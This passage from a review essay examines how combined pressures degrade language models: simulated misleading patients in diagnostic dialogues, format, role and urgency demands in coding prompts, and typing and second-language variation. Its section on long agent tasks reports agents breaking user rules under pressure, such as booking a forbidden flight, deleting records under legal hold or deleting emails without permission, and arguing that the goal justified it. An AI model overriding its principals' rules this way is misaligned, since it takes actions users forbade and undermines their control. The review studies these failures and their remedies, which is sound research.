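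A patient's mistaken belief is easier to correct than a false account of the facts, because the true facts are still in the conversation. Zuo and colleagues simulated patients who insisted on a wrong diagnosis and played down evidence against it, but did not invent or omit any facts. Accuracy fell by between 7 points (Gemini 1.5 Pro) and 39 points (ChatGPT-3.5). When the researchers had a separate reasoning model, o1-mini, make the final diagnosis from the finished conversation, accuracy rose by about 10 to 39 points for most models.

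Extra reasoning has mixed results. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) showed models a clinician's list of possible diagnoses that left out the right one. The rate at which GPT-5 included the right diagnosis fell by 10.4 points without reasoning, but by only 1.7 to 4.4 points at its higher reasoning settings. In *MedDialBench*, four of the models playing doctors ran without extended reasoning. Gemini used it at a high setting and still had the largest loss in the study, 54.1 points when patients combined denial with invented symptoms.

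### The simulated patients, the judge and the cases

All these results depend on how one model, Claude Opus 4.5, played the patients. Luo and colleagues chose it because it carried out all nine scripted behaviours they checked in a pilot, while the three alternatives carried out two to six. In a later check of 70 dialogues with difficult patients, it fully showed the assigned behaviours in 94%. That check measured whether a behaviour appeared but not how strongly, so patients may have invented more when they had a second behaviour to perform. The patient with the drug reaction made up his headache and neck pain spontaneously.

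Simulated patients may also lie differently from people. *The Average Patient* (2026) compared 17 models with students who filled in a questionnaire about post-traumatic symptoms. Some had been injured, while others were pretending in order to get a tuition discount. The pretenders answered "not at all" about 0.9 times as often as injured students with the same total score. For models playing an injured student, the ratio was at most 0.37, so they reported a wider range of symptoms. When told to pretend, 15 of the 17 models raised their total scores and gave more extreme answers, while people did not raise their totals. If patients in consultations behave like the pretending students, a model told to invent symptoms may exaggerate more than a real patient would.

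Detailed scripts seem to make simulated patients more convincing. In *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026), psychology experts interviewed simulated psychiatric patients and flagged errors in 16 of 30 interviews when the model playing the patient had only the raw case, compared with 4 of 30 when it had a structured profile. *MedDialBench* used case-specific scripts, but its published check of patient behaviour relied on a model rather than clinicians.

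The model judge, Qwen3-Max, is a smaller concern. It agreed closely with a second judge, Gemini 3 Pro, on 220 diagnoses, with a kappa of 0.88 (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). It also matched human labels on all 15 dialogues used to select it, although that is a very small sample. Agreement on whether false information had caused an error was much weaker, at 0.47, so the finding that doctors were misled equally often however many questions they asked is less certain than the accuracy results.

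The researchers began with 107 cases and kept the 85 that at least one doctor had diagnosed correctly with a cooperative patient. This is reasonable, since a case that nobody can solve can't show a decline. But some cases may have qualified through a single lucky diagnosis. If the researchers calculated the baseline from the same dialogues, it would be slightly too high, and so would the losses from each behaviour. Both rules predict a lower combined accuracy when the baseline is higher, so the interactions would look smaller than they are. This selection therefore can't explain why pairs with invented symptoms did worse than predicted.

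The choice of pairs limits the conclusions more. Five dimensions with two levels each allow 40 pairs, and Luo and colleagues tested six, all at the extreme levels. They call invented symptoms the "sole driver" of super-additive harm, but they did not test other pairs, such as denial with incoherent speech. They left out the moderate levels because the effects were too small to reveal interactions, yet incoherent speech had no harmful effect alone and was part of the largest interaction. Mild behaviours might combine in the same way, and patients who are a little vague and a little reluctant are probably common.

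### Related studies and real patients

No other group seems to have repeated the experiment. The closest comparison comes from Mansouri, Marvania and colleagues (2026), in *VeriSim*, who gave simulated patients communication barriers such as poor memory, a limited medical vocabulary or distress. A checking system compared each reply with the patient's record and made the patient model rewrite false statements. The researchers varied the number of barriers for one doctor model, Qwen-2.5-72B:

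| Barriers | Additive prediction | Multiplicative prediction | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 84.5% |
| 1 | – | – | 74.8% |
| 2 | 65.1% | 66.2% | 69.2% |
| 3 | 55.4% | 58.6% | 66.5% |

The predictions assume that each barrier alone does the average harm of a single barrier. Two or three barriers together did less harm than either rule predicts, which supports the idea that combinations are unusually damaging because of false facts. But the averages cover different mixtures of barriers, so they could hide a strong interaction in one particular pair.

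Single barriers did more harm in the study by Mansouri and colleagues than incoherent speech did in *MedDialBench*. Mansouri and colleagues limited replies to 50 words, so an unclear answer could leave out more of the facts, whereas the incoherent patients in *MedDialBench* talked freely. They also used an older model as the doctor. Their simulated patients invented symptoms at a rate of 24.2% without the checking system and 6.7% with it. A weaker model than Claude Opus 4.5 played those patients, but the figures show that a patient model can add unscripted falsehoods.

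Evidence from conversations between people suggests that ordinary contradictions do little harm to newer models. Li, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Idealized Patients*, collected 692 real and role-played consultations in which patients contradicted themselves, made false medical claims, diagnosed themselves or resisted care. They asked 11 models to write the doctor's next reply. GPT-5 mishandled 2 of the 91 contradictions and Llama-3.1-8B mishandled 24. This fits the small loss from occasional contradictions in *MedDialBench*. The researchers then used a simulated patient to continue the 189 conversations in which models had made mistakes, and the models corrected only four of those mistakes. The study did not measure the effect of combining behaviours.

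Studies with real people show how models perform in more natural conditions but not which behaviours cause the failures. Luo and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Andrew Bean and colleagues (2025), in which models scored 94.9% alone and 34.5% when human participants consulted them. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's AMIE system with patients who had urgent-care appointments at a Boston clinic. For the 98 patients analysed, AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases and ranked it first in 56%. Doctors watched every conversation and did not have to stop any.

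Those patients had volunteered, had a single main complaint and were about to see a doctor, so few of them had an obvious reason to invent symptoms. The researchers did not vary how patients behaved, and it would be unethical to ask sick people to mislead a system involved in their care. Several trained actors could safely play each case honestly, with facts withheld, with symptoms invented and with both. This would test how the two behaviours interact without using a model to play the patient.

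## Combined format, role and urgency demands in coding prompts

Companies that use an assistant to write software often put several demands in one prompt, such as a machine-readable output format, a role like senior developer, and a warning that the work is urgent. These demands contain no false information, unlike the invented symptoms behind most of the super-additive harm in medical consultations. In a September 2026 study, Jadhav and colleagues tested whether such demands still harm performance when combined.

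They gave five OpenAI models the 164 problems of HumanEval+, each of which asks for a short Python function. An answer counted as correct only if it passed every one of about 764 automatic tests. The prompts varied in three ways:

- **Format:** free-form code, JSON (the code inside a labelled text string) or XML (the code between tags)
- **Role:** none, a developer, or a senior Python developer with 15 years' experience
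- **Urgency:** none, a request for thorough and accurate work (moderate), or a production outage with a threat of job loss (extreme)

The researchers tested all 27 combinations, which makes 27 × 164 × 5 = 22,140 answers.

### The largest interaction

Jadhav and colleagues subtracted the additive rule's prediction from the observed score, using a bare prompt as the baseline. The largest gap was for GPT-4o-mini with JSON, the senior role and moderate urgency. The scores for the role and for moderate urgency alone follow from the paper's predictions:

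| Prompt | Problems solved | Score | Change from bare prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | 121 | 73.8% | – |
| JSON only | 130 | 79.3% | +5.5 |
| Senior role only | 117 | 71.3% | −2.4 |
| Moderate urgency only | 135 | 82.3% | +8.5 |
| All three, additive prediction | 140 | 85.4% | +11.6 |
| All three, observed | 120 | 73.2% | −0.6 |

The observed score is 12.2 points, or 20 problems, below the prediction. The multiplicative rule predicts 85.5%, so the choice of rule makes no difference here.

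Jadhav and colleagues describe the gap as about 20 additional failures, but that is relative to the prediction. With all three demands, the model solved one fewer problem than with the bare prompt, so most of the interaction consists of gains that did not add up. Some of the gains may have overlapped. If the nine problems gained with JSON were all among the 14 gained with urgency, the expected total would be 131 instead of 140, which would account for nine of the 20 missing problems.

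Combining the demands still led to 15 fewer solved problems than urgency alone. But performance did not fall steadily as demands were added. GPT-4o-mini's lowest score across the 27 conditions was 70.1%, with the plain developer role and no other demand. GPT-4o's lowest was 75.0%, with JSON and the developer role but no urgency. Adding either level of urgency to that prompt raised its score.

### A weak bare prompt

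The additive prediction for three demands is the sum of the three single-demand scores minus twice the bare score, so a bare score that is one point too low makes the prediction two points too high. If the bare score were 79.9% instead of 73.8% and the other scores were unchanged, the largest interaction would disappear.

The bare scores seem too low. The *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (2024) gives 84.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 86.0% for GPT-4o on the same benchmark, compared with 73.8% and 79.3% here. The bare prompt had no role, no urgency and no format requirement, so it may have contained little more than the function to complete. In *Prompting Science Report 1* (2025), the same two models scored 12 and 9 points lower on difficult science questions when the prompt lacked a formatting instruction.

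The results for o3-mini, a model that reasons before answering, support the same conclusion. It solved 59.8% of the problems with the bare prompt but averaged about 88% with either JSON or XML. Jadhav and colleagues suggest that a required format gives the model a useful template. However, every prompt with at least one demand scored 77% or more, including those that added only a role or a warning about urgency. A fault in the bare prompt, or in how the program extracted code from the replies, would be a simpler explanation. The researchers left o3-mini out of the interaction analysis because its gains of 20 to 30 points from single demands could not be additive. The GPT-4o models may have had a milder form of the same problem.

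A weak bare prompt is probably only part of the explanation. Across the eight combinations that included a role, urgency or both, JSON lowered GPT-4o-mini's average score from about 78.6% with free-form code to 74.9%. JSON therefore seems to have helped when it was the only demand and hurt when there were others, but the harm was closer to 4 points than 12.

*More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five optional components in an AI agent. It fitted a model to every condition at once to avoid relying on one baseline. An additive model explained 87% of the variance in scores left out of the fit, while one with interactions between pairs explained 75%. This doesn't rule out interactions, because with only 32 scores to fit, the interaction terms may have captured noise.

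### Differences between the models

The study's average interactions, over the eight combinations that included all three demands, were:

| Model | Bare prompt | Range over 27 prompts | Average interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 73.8% | 70.1–84.8% | −7.6 |
| GPT-4o | 79.3% | 75.0–87.8% | −4.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 87.2% | 83.5–90.2% | +1.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.6% | 84.8–90.9% | +1.3 |

Jadhav and colleagues conclude that the weakness depends on a model's architecture or training rather than its size, and note that OpenAI designed GPT-4.1 to follow instructions better. The GPT-4.1 models also had much less to gain. GPT-4.1 mini's best score was only 3 points above its score with the bare prompt, so its gains from each demand alone could not add up to a large, false prediction of improvement. For GPT-4o, by contrast, the additive rule predicts 92.1% to 94.5% on the four combinations with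 XML, although the model's best score with any prompt was 87.8%.

That problem also affects the comparison of formats. The abstract reports larger interactions with JSON than with XML, but this is true only of GPT-4o-mini, where they averaged −10.7 points with JSON and −4.6 with XML. For GPT-4o, the averages were −1.1 with JSON and −7.3 with XML. Yet XML had higher actual scores than JSON in all eight matching combinations for the two models. Actual scores are a better guide for developers choosing between formats, because a large interaction can mean only that the prediction was too optimistic.

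Urgency generally helped, whereas pressure did harm in medical conversations. This may be because the coding prompts did not push towards a wrong answer, and the moderate version was largely a request to be careful. GPT-4o's scores followed an inverted U, averaging 80.8% without urgency, 86.2% with moderate urgency and 83.5% with extreme urgency. The other three models in the table did best with extreme urgency.

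### Token limits, code extraction and repeated runs

The four models in the table could write at most 512 tokens per answer. That is enough for most short functions, but a model asked to be thorough might add explanations and reach the limit before finishing the code. *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) reports a large effect from a token limit. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 88.7% of a set of hard maths problems in free-form text, but 52.5% with a detailed JSON form and a limit of 2,048 tokens, which 49% of its answers hit. Raising the limit to 8,192 tokens brought its score back to 84.0%.

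GPT-4o-mini behaved differently in Fan's tests. Its score fell from 62.3% to 34.3% with the detailed form, although none of its answers hit the limit, and quadrupling the limit hardly helped. The loss grew with the complexity of the form. In a separate batch, it scored 59.0% in free-form text, 58.3% with a simple form, 47.1% with a medium one and 36.3% with the detailed one. The JSON in the coding study was closer to the simple form, since it only had to hold the code.

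Errors in extracting the code are another possible cause. Jadhav and colleagues corrected one common mistake in reading line breaks inside JSON that would have reduced pass rates almost to zero. Their program also tried several ways of recovering code from malformed replies and recorded which one it used. But the paper doesn't separate failures caused by faulty code from those caused by truncation or extraction.

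Each model answered each problem once per prompt. The researchers turned off random sampling for every model except o3-mini, but commercial models' answers can still vary. Fan saw GPT-4o-mini's free-form score on 100 maths problems shift by up to about 6 points between batches. Reasoning models usually vary more. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) found that o3-mini's score on 30 competition problems ranged from 70% to 100% over 50 runs. Scores on 164 problems should vary less, but the interaction formula magnifies any variation because it combines five scores and counts the bare one twice. If each score typically shifted by 1.5 points on a rerun, the interaction would shift by about 4.2 points (1.5 × √8).

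All eight of GPT-4o-mini's interactions were negative, but they share the same bare score, so they are not eight independent results. The significance tests compare pairs of prompts and do not test the interaction itself. The main test compared extreme urgency alone with the combination of JSON, the senior role and moderate urgency. GPT-4o-mini solved 22 problems only with the first prompt and 6 only with the second (*p* = 0.004). The researchers chose this pair from 48 possible pairs by taking the best of six single demands and the worst of eight triple combinations, and the result would not be significant after a standard correction for that many comparisons.

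### Other wordings and newer models

The study used one wording for each level of each demand, so its results may depend on those wordings. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) found that the effect of an expert role varied with the model and the length of the role's description.

The way a system imposes a format may matter too. Jadhav and colleagues only asked for JSON in the prompt, whereas many products also block any token that would break the format. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), asking three open-weight models for JSON barely reduced their accuracy on school maths, but enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 25.3 points. *The Format Tax* (2026) instead reports that, across a wider range of tasks, most of the loss came from the request itself.

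All five models are old by the standards of late 2026. *The Format Tax* found that recent closed models lost almost no accuracy when they had to use a structured format, while most open-weight models still did. Fan suspects that the tests were too easy for the closed models. On competition maths, Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% with JSON, a difference of seven problems out of 133 that could be due to chance. None of these studies repeats the combination of format, role and urgency on newer models.

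### Second-language phrasing and typing errors

People can also make a prompt harder to read without adding any demands. In *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested four models on six benchmarks. They used software to rewrite the prompts in the style of someone writing English as a second language, with changes such as missing articles and altered word order. Eight versions imitated speakers of different first languages. They then added typing errors at three rates to both the original and rewritten prompts.

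Their interaction score is the observed result minus the additive prediction, as in the coding study. The results on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, show how it works. The figures below use the highest rate of typing errors and average the eight rewritten versions:

| Model | Original | Rewritten | Typing errors | Additive prediction | Multiplicative prediction | Both, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
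| GPT-5.2 | 96.8 | 77.2 | 91.0 | 71.4 | 72.6 | 70.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 95.5 | 75.4 | 88.9 | 68.8 | 70.1 | 67.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.2 | 65.7 | 68.1 | 46.6 | 51.3 | 47.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 76.9 | 57.5 | 58.1 | 38.7 | 43.4 | 40.8 |

Every observed score was within about 2 points of the additive prediction, and the average interaction across all three error rates was close to zero. But all four models did 2 to 4 points worse than the multiplicative prediction.

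On the knowledge test MMLU and on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text, the combined pressures did less harm than the sum of their separate effects. The difference on HellaSwag averaged only 0.9 points. On MMLU, nearly all of the difference came from Llama-3-8B, whose combined score was about 11 points above the additive prediction. The other three models scored within about 1.3 points of their predictions.

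### How overlap makes combined harm smaller

When two loads make some of the same answers wrong, their combined harm is less than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly. Rewriting alone makes 20 of those answers wrong, and typing errors alone make 15 wrong. If 10 answers are in both groups, the two loads together make 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 answers wrong, leaving 65 correct instead of the 55 that the additive rule predicts.

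Damage to the questions could cause such an overlap. In samples the research team checked, the rewritten prompts kept their meaning and key information only 60% to 73% of the time, depending on the version. For prompts with typing errors, the figure fell from 88% at the lowest error rate to 63% at the highest. If rewriting removes a number that a maths problem needs and the model fails the problem as a result, adding typing errors can't lower its score on that problem any further. Some of the losses therefore reflect missing information rather than difficulty with unusual English.

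Llama-3-8B's result on MMLU may have a different cause. Its interaction stayed close to 11 points across the rewritten versions and error rates, although heavier errors should have left more room for overlap. A constant gap would appear if any change to the original wording lowered the score by the same 11 points, but only once, even when changes were combined. That could happen if some of the original questions were in the model's training data. An original score that was too high for some other reason would have the same effect, just as a bare score that is too low can make combined demands look super-additive.

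Results on the three tests with longer answers were mixed. Harm was close to additive on the instruction-following test IFEval and slightly more than additive on AlpacaFarm, which compares pairs of answers. On MT-Bench, where a language model rated conversations from 0 to 5, the average interaction ranged from −0.15 for DeepSeek-V3.2 to +0.12 for Qwen2.5-7B. These ratings differed from human ratings by 0.9 points on average in a sample of 96 replies, so interactions this small are hard to interpret.

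Liu and colleagues always added the typing errors after rewriting the prompt, and this order may matter. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) applied pairs of small changes, such as typing errors and extra quotation marks, to MMLU questions. Most pairs lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy more than one change alone, for a total drop of up to about 45%, but a few partly cancelled out. Reversing the order of the two changes could change the score substantially.

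## Rule-keeping and state-tracking in long agent tasks

An *agent* is a language model that works through tools, such as a file system or a payment system. The model chooses an action, a program carries it out and adds the result to the history, and the model chooses again, sometimes hundreds of times. The coding prompts set out every demand at the start, but the demands on an agent build up as it works. Suppose the insurance company tells an agent to settle 40 claims by the end of the day and never to pay more than $2,000 without a manager's approval. Every document the agent opens makes the history longer, so by the afternoon the approval rule may be thousands of words back. The payment system fails and the agent has to retry, and it must keep track of which claims it has paid as the deadline gets closer.

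OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures of this kind in a model built for long tasks. Tests before the model's internal release had missed them, and OpenAI paused access while it added new tests and monitoring.

### Losing track of the state

In *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, Song and Cai (2026) tested agents on three simulated tasks. The main task is a puzzle in which the agent moves objects between rooms and containers in a set order. In another, it finds a route through doors that depend on keys and switches, and in the third, it runs a chain of tools that need each other's outputs. The simulator tracked the true state after every action, so the researchers could compare it with the agent's own record.

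The experiment varied two loads. State size is the number of things to track (5, 10, 20 or 40), and dependency is the number of conditions that link them (1, 2, 4 or 6). Claude Haiku 4.5 made 100 attempts at each of the 16 combinations, with a limit of 40 steps.

In the puzzle, Haiku always succeeded at size 5 and never at size 20 or above. At size 10, its success depended on the number of conditions. Both loads mattered in the route task, and the tool task became impossible soonest. A finer scan of the puzzle at the lowest dependency found the boundary at a size of about 14 for Haiku, 19 for GPT-4o mini, 16 for GPT-4o and 10 for Llama 3 70B. GPT-4o mini got further than the larger GPT-4o, although Song and Cai conclude that stronger models reach the boundary later. All four models are weak by the standards of late 2026.

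The evidence for a sudden collapse has some weaknesses. Song and Cai looked for a drop of more than 30 points between neighbouring sizes, but each size is double the one before. Even a straight-line decline from 100% at size 5 to zero at size 20 would meet that threshold, because it would lose 67 points between sizes 10 and 20. They also chose the puzzle as their main task partly because, in a pilot, success had dropped by at least 20 points between neighbouring levels of dependency. The step limit could also cause a sudden drop. If larger puzzles need more moves, one that needs 41 exceeds the limit and can't be solved, however well the agent tracks the state.

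### Whether compounding would produce the same curve

Song and Cai argue that accumulating errors would cause a fairly gradual decline, so a sharp one suggests a limit on how much state a model can maintain. But accumulating errors can also cause a sharp decline if the error rate grows by a constant factor with each extra thing to track, as in the earlier 50-step example. Suppose the error rate per step is 0.1% at size 5 and grows by 35% with each extra thing. An agent that needs 40 correct steps would then succeed 96% of the time at size 5, 84% at size 10, 55% at size 14 and 2% at size 20. This is close to the pattern for Haiku, even though the error rate in this example does not jump at any size, so success rates alone are not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

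In failed runs near the boundary, the agent's record of the state usually failed before its actions did. Song and Cai counted the record as failed when it matched less than half of the true state, averaged over a few steps, and compared that point with the first invalid action. The record failed first in 71% to 78% of these runs, depending on the task and model, typically by two steps. The action failed first in at most 3%. Averaging tends to date the record's failure late, which makes the result more convincing. But the model chose its actions by reading the record, so a wrong record was always a likely cause of an invalid action.

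In the puzzle, the average accuracy of Haiku's record fell from 84% three steps before the first invalid action to 68%, 51% and then 39% at the action itself. This quick decline may combine sudden failures that happened at different times in different runs. In at least half the runs, accuracy had already fallen below 50% by two steps before the invalid action. If those runs were still below 50% at that step, the others must have averaged more than 86% to bring the mean to 68%.

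Errors can also cause more errors. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running total over many turns, and edited the history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong. With a correct history, very large models were still almost perfect at turn 100, but these models made more mistakes as the share of wrong answers in the history increased. Their error rate was therefore not constant, and one slip could lead to a rapid collapse. However, Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

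*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, concludes that agents' performance declines non-linearly as tasks get longer. Errors compounding across steps would be enough to cause this decline, so the conclusion does not imply a threshold.

### Rules under deadlines and obstacles

An agent can also know the state of its task and still break a rule. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* first tested this with travel planning, without adding urgent wording. In one version, the task took more than 50 steps instead of the usual 10 to 20. In another, the tools sometimes returned errors or incomplete results. Both changes lowered the share of rules that agents kept. That share fell more for rules set by the user, such as a budget or a ban on flying, than for common-sense ones, such as visiting cities in a reasonable order.

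The main experiment used 1,000 tasks in travel, web browsing, general tool use and medicine, with low-pressure and high-pressure versions. Some tasks were impossible within the rules, and for those the right response was to explain why and stop. The table shows the average percentage of rules kept at each step and the percentage of tasks that counted as successful. The last column shows a rating from 0 to 5 of how far the agent argued for breaking a rule.

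| Model | Rules kept, low pressure | Rules kept, high pressure | Success, low pressure | Success, high pressure | Rationalisation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.1 | 54.5 | 60.9 | 69.0 | 4.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.2 | 46.8 | 66.3 | 58.5 | 4.4 |
| Llama-3-70B | 43.1 | 39.7 | 48.1 | 50.0 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.8 | 32.8 | 12.2 | 11.6 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.6 | 32.2 | 13.1 | 9.2 | 1.6 |

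GPT-4o failed 28.9% of the rule checks under low pressure and 45.5% under high pressure. One forbidden booking could fail the check at every later step, so these percentages are not the shares of runs in which it broke a rule. The test used only two levels of pressure, too few to tell whether performance fell gradually or suddenly.

In one task, the agent had to get a user to Tokyo by 9 a.m. without flying, and the fastest train would arrive five hours late. Under high pressure, the agent reasoned that the urgency justified an exception and decided to book a flight. Without the urgent wording, it told the user that no permitted route was available.

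The researchers conclude that capable agents trade safety for success. GPT-4o's results fit this best, since it followed fewer rules and succeeded more often. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse on both measures. The success rate also includes justified refusals of impossible tasks, so GPT-4o's gain may not come entirely from breaking rules.

*PropensityBench* (2025) raised the pressure in several steps, through messages from simulated managers and other authorities. Models differed in the pressure level at which they first used a forbidden tool, and they tried the permitted tool fewer times as pressure grew. The graphs plot running totals, which can only rise, so a steep section shows where many first failures occurred, but the graphs cannot show any later recovery.

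### Forgetting a rule or overriding it

An agent may break a rule because it has lost track of it, which is a failure of ability, or it may know the rule and break it to finish the task. The rationalisation score was meant to separate these cases. GPT-4o read each agent's reasoning and gave 0 for a firm refusal, 2 for forgetting or confusion, and 5 for an argument that the goal justified the violation. Its ratings agreed well with those of human annotators.

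The averages do not establish the researchers' inference that small models forget rules while stronger ones justify breaking them. Qwen3-8B's average of 1.6 could come from many cases of forgetting or from a mixture of refusals and excuses. An agent's stated reason may also differ from the real cause of its action.

Experiments that change one condition at a time give better evidence. If repeating the rule stops the violations, the agent had probably lost track of it. If removing the pressure stops them while the rule stays equally available, the agent was overriding the rule.

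Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, varied the pressure to finish. They wrote three office tasks that agents could not complete without breaking a documented rule. In one, an agent had to shrink a set of records below a size limit, but could do so only by deleting records under a legal hold. The agent could always stop and report the problem. Under pressure, the prompt told it not to leave the task unfinished, and the program urged it on up to six times when it tried to stop. Some runs also included a simulated user, who either gave no response or asked the agent to justify its last action. The table shows the percentage of runs with a violation, from 48 runs per model in each condition:

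| Model | No added pressure | Pressure, no user | Pressure, silent user | Pressure, questioning user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 27.1 | 16.7 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 33.3 | 72.9 | 41.7 | 33.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 35.4 | 54.2 | 37.5 | 39.6 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 47.9 | 79.2 | 62.5 | 52.1 |
| Average | 29.2 | 58.3 | 39.6 | 31.8 |

The rule was in the same documents throughout, so forgetting probably does not explain the increase. The questioning user did not mention the rule, yet violations fell almost to their original level. The questions cannot explain the whole drop, because even a silent user lowered the rate by nearly 19 points. Runs with a user also paused for approval before the agent's first change to a file or database, which may have helped.

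GPT-5.6 Luna's average combines very different results across tasks. Under pressure with no user, it broke the rule in 11 of 16 runs of the records task, 2 of 16 runs of a data-sharing task, and none of the 16 runs of a software task, where breaking the rule meant releasing software without approval. A tester who used only the software task would have concluded that pressure had no effect on the model.

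The same pressure helped when success was possible. On ten difficult optimisation problems, it raised the three other models' share of runs with a valid solution from 60.0% to 78.9%. A company that tests an agent only on tasks the agent can complete would see the benefit of persistence but not the harm.

### Rules that are far back in the history

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, tested whether agents lose track of rules when nobody is pressing them to finish. In one example, a user asks an agent to tidy an inbox but to delete nothing without approval, talks about other things, and later asks it to continue. The researchers varied the length of the history and whether the user repeated the rule at the end. The long histories had only about 6,000 tokens. The table shows how often agents completed the task safely, in per cent:

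| Model | Short, repeated | Short, not repeated | Long, repeated | Additive prediction | Long, not repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89.3 | 90.3 | 88.7 | 89.7 | 76.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 84.9 | 87.2 | 84.3 | 86.6 | 73.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.6 | 79.6 | 85.6 | 84.6 | 79.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.9 | 91.1 | 82.5 | 83.7 | 47.0 |

All seven models in the study did worse than the additive rule predicts, and for these four models the multiplicative prediction is almost the same. GPT-5.5 completed the task but broke the rule in 1.0% of runs with no added load, 1.0% with either load alone, and 12.4% with both.

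Leaving out the repetition matters only when the history is long, because repeating a rule adds little if the user has just stated it. Since repeating the rule prevented most of the harm, the agents seem to have lost track of it rather than rejected it. Two history lengths are too few to show whether there is a threshold.

### Rules that disappear from summaries

When an agent's history approaches the limit of the context window, many agent programs replace it with a model-written summary, a step called compaction. The summary can omit a rule entirely. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) gave seven models rules, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, and later a request that would break them. The models never carried out the request while the full history was present, but did so 30% of the time after the history was summarized once. With no rule at all, they did so 47% of the time.

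Chen also showed that the missing rule caused the violations. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60% of runs with a summary that left it out, and in none when Chen put the rule back into the same summary. As the word limit for summaries fell from 300 to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule dropped from 88% to 23%, and the violation rate rose from 7% to 28%.

A summary can distort the task as well. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails to delete but to wait for permission before deleting any. Before compaction, it deleted no emails in 100 sessions. After compaction, it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions, or 13 if the user repeated the rule. In one session, the summary had changed the task from suggesting emails to delete to deleting them, which may explain why repeating the rule did not always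 work.

Ordinary performance scores can miss this loss. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on research and programming jobs that took hours. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether compaction, which replaces earlier context with a summary, began at 160,000 tokens or 380,000, because their work was saved in files they could read again. But in a programming task with three rules against cheating, the first summary left out an average of 0.92 rules out of three, the tenth left out 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65.

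That loss is concentrated early, with about a third of it in the first summary. Some of the later rise may come from a changing mix of models, since models differed in how often they summarized and how many rules they left out. GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73 rules per summary and Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51. Losing rules also did not start the cheating, which began before the first summary in the runs where it occurred.

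### Whether outside storage restores performance

Keeping rules outside the summary works well when the agent has only lost track of them. Chen saved the exact text of each rule, about 47 tokens, and added it back after every compaction, and violations returned to zero in all seven models. Wang and colleagues used a separate program to collect users' rules, which raised the share that survived compaction from an average of 17% to more than 90%. These agents recovered as soon as the rule was back in their context, unlike the people in the cusp model, whose recovery lags behind the fall in load.

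Shen and colleagues stored rules in a library, restored the relevant ones when a task resumed, and checked each proposed action before it ran. GPT-5.5's rate of safe completion in long histories rose from 76.3% to 94.0%, with no violations. Qwen3.5-4B's rate rose from 47.0% to 76.3% with restored rules alone, 77.1% with action checks alone, and 81.2% with both. The two remedies prevent many of the same failures, but the check also catches actions that break a rule the agent already has.

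Outside storage can also preserve facts and plans. *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026) examined what happens when a program removes an agent's earlier reasoning. Its measure of risk to later behaviour was 67.3% when the removed reasoning contained plans or conclusions that the agent had not written down elsewhere, and 36.2% otherwise. Within the same tasks, the gap was about 20 points, with a wide margin of error. *HyMem* (2026) describes an agent that stores its goals and milestones separately. Removing that memory lowered the agent's success rate by 9.0 points on a web research test and 18.6 points on a test of general assistant tasks.

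Storage does not help if the agent does not use it or writes the wrong things in it. When Salle and colleagues saved the full history to a file that agents could consult, scores did not improve, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score for reproducing research papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. The agents in Song and Cai's study already kept a structured record of the state, but their performance still collapsed because a model had to update the record after each action. The insurance company's payment system could record each payment itself, so the list of paid claims would not depend on the agent's notes.

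Agents that override rules need further measures. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* tested hiding urgent messages and failed tool calls from the part of the agent that makes plans. Under high pressure, this raised the share of rules kept from 46.8% to 55.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only from 54.5% to 56.1% for GPT-4o. Lee and colleagues told agents to record the reason for each decision and the evidence behind it. With no user present, this cut violations under pressure from 27.1% to 2.1% for GPT-5.6 Luna. gpt-oss-20b wrote the notes in all 48 runs but broke the rules just as often as before.

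## How to test for sudden breakdown before deployment

Suppose a hospital wants an assistant that reads a patient's record, asks the patient questions and recommends how soon a doctor should see them. Its most dangerous error is under-triage, such as telling someone with an emergency to wait. Before any patient relies on the assistant, the hospital needs to know how much load makes such errors common.

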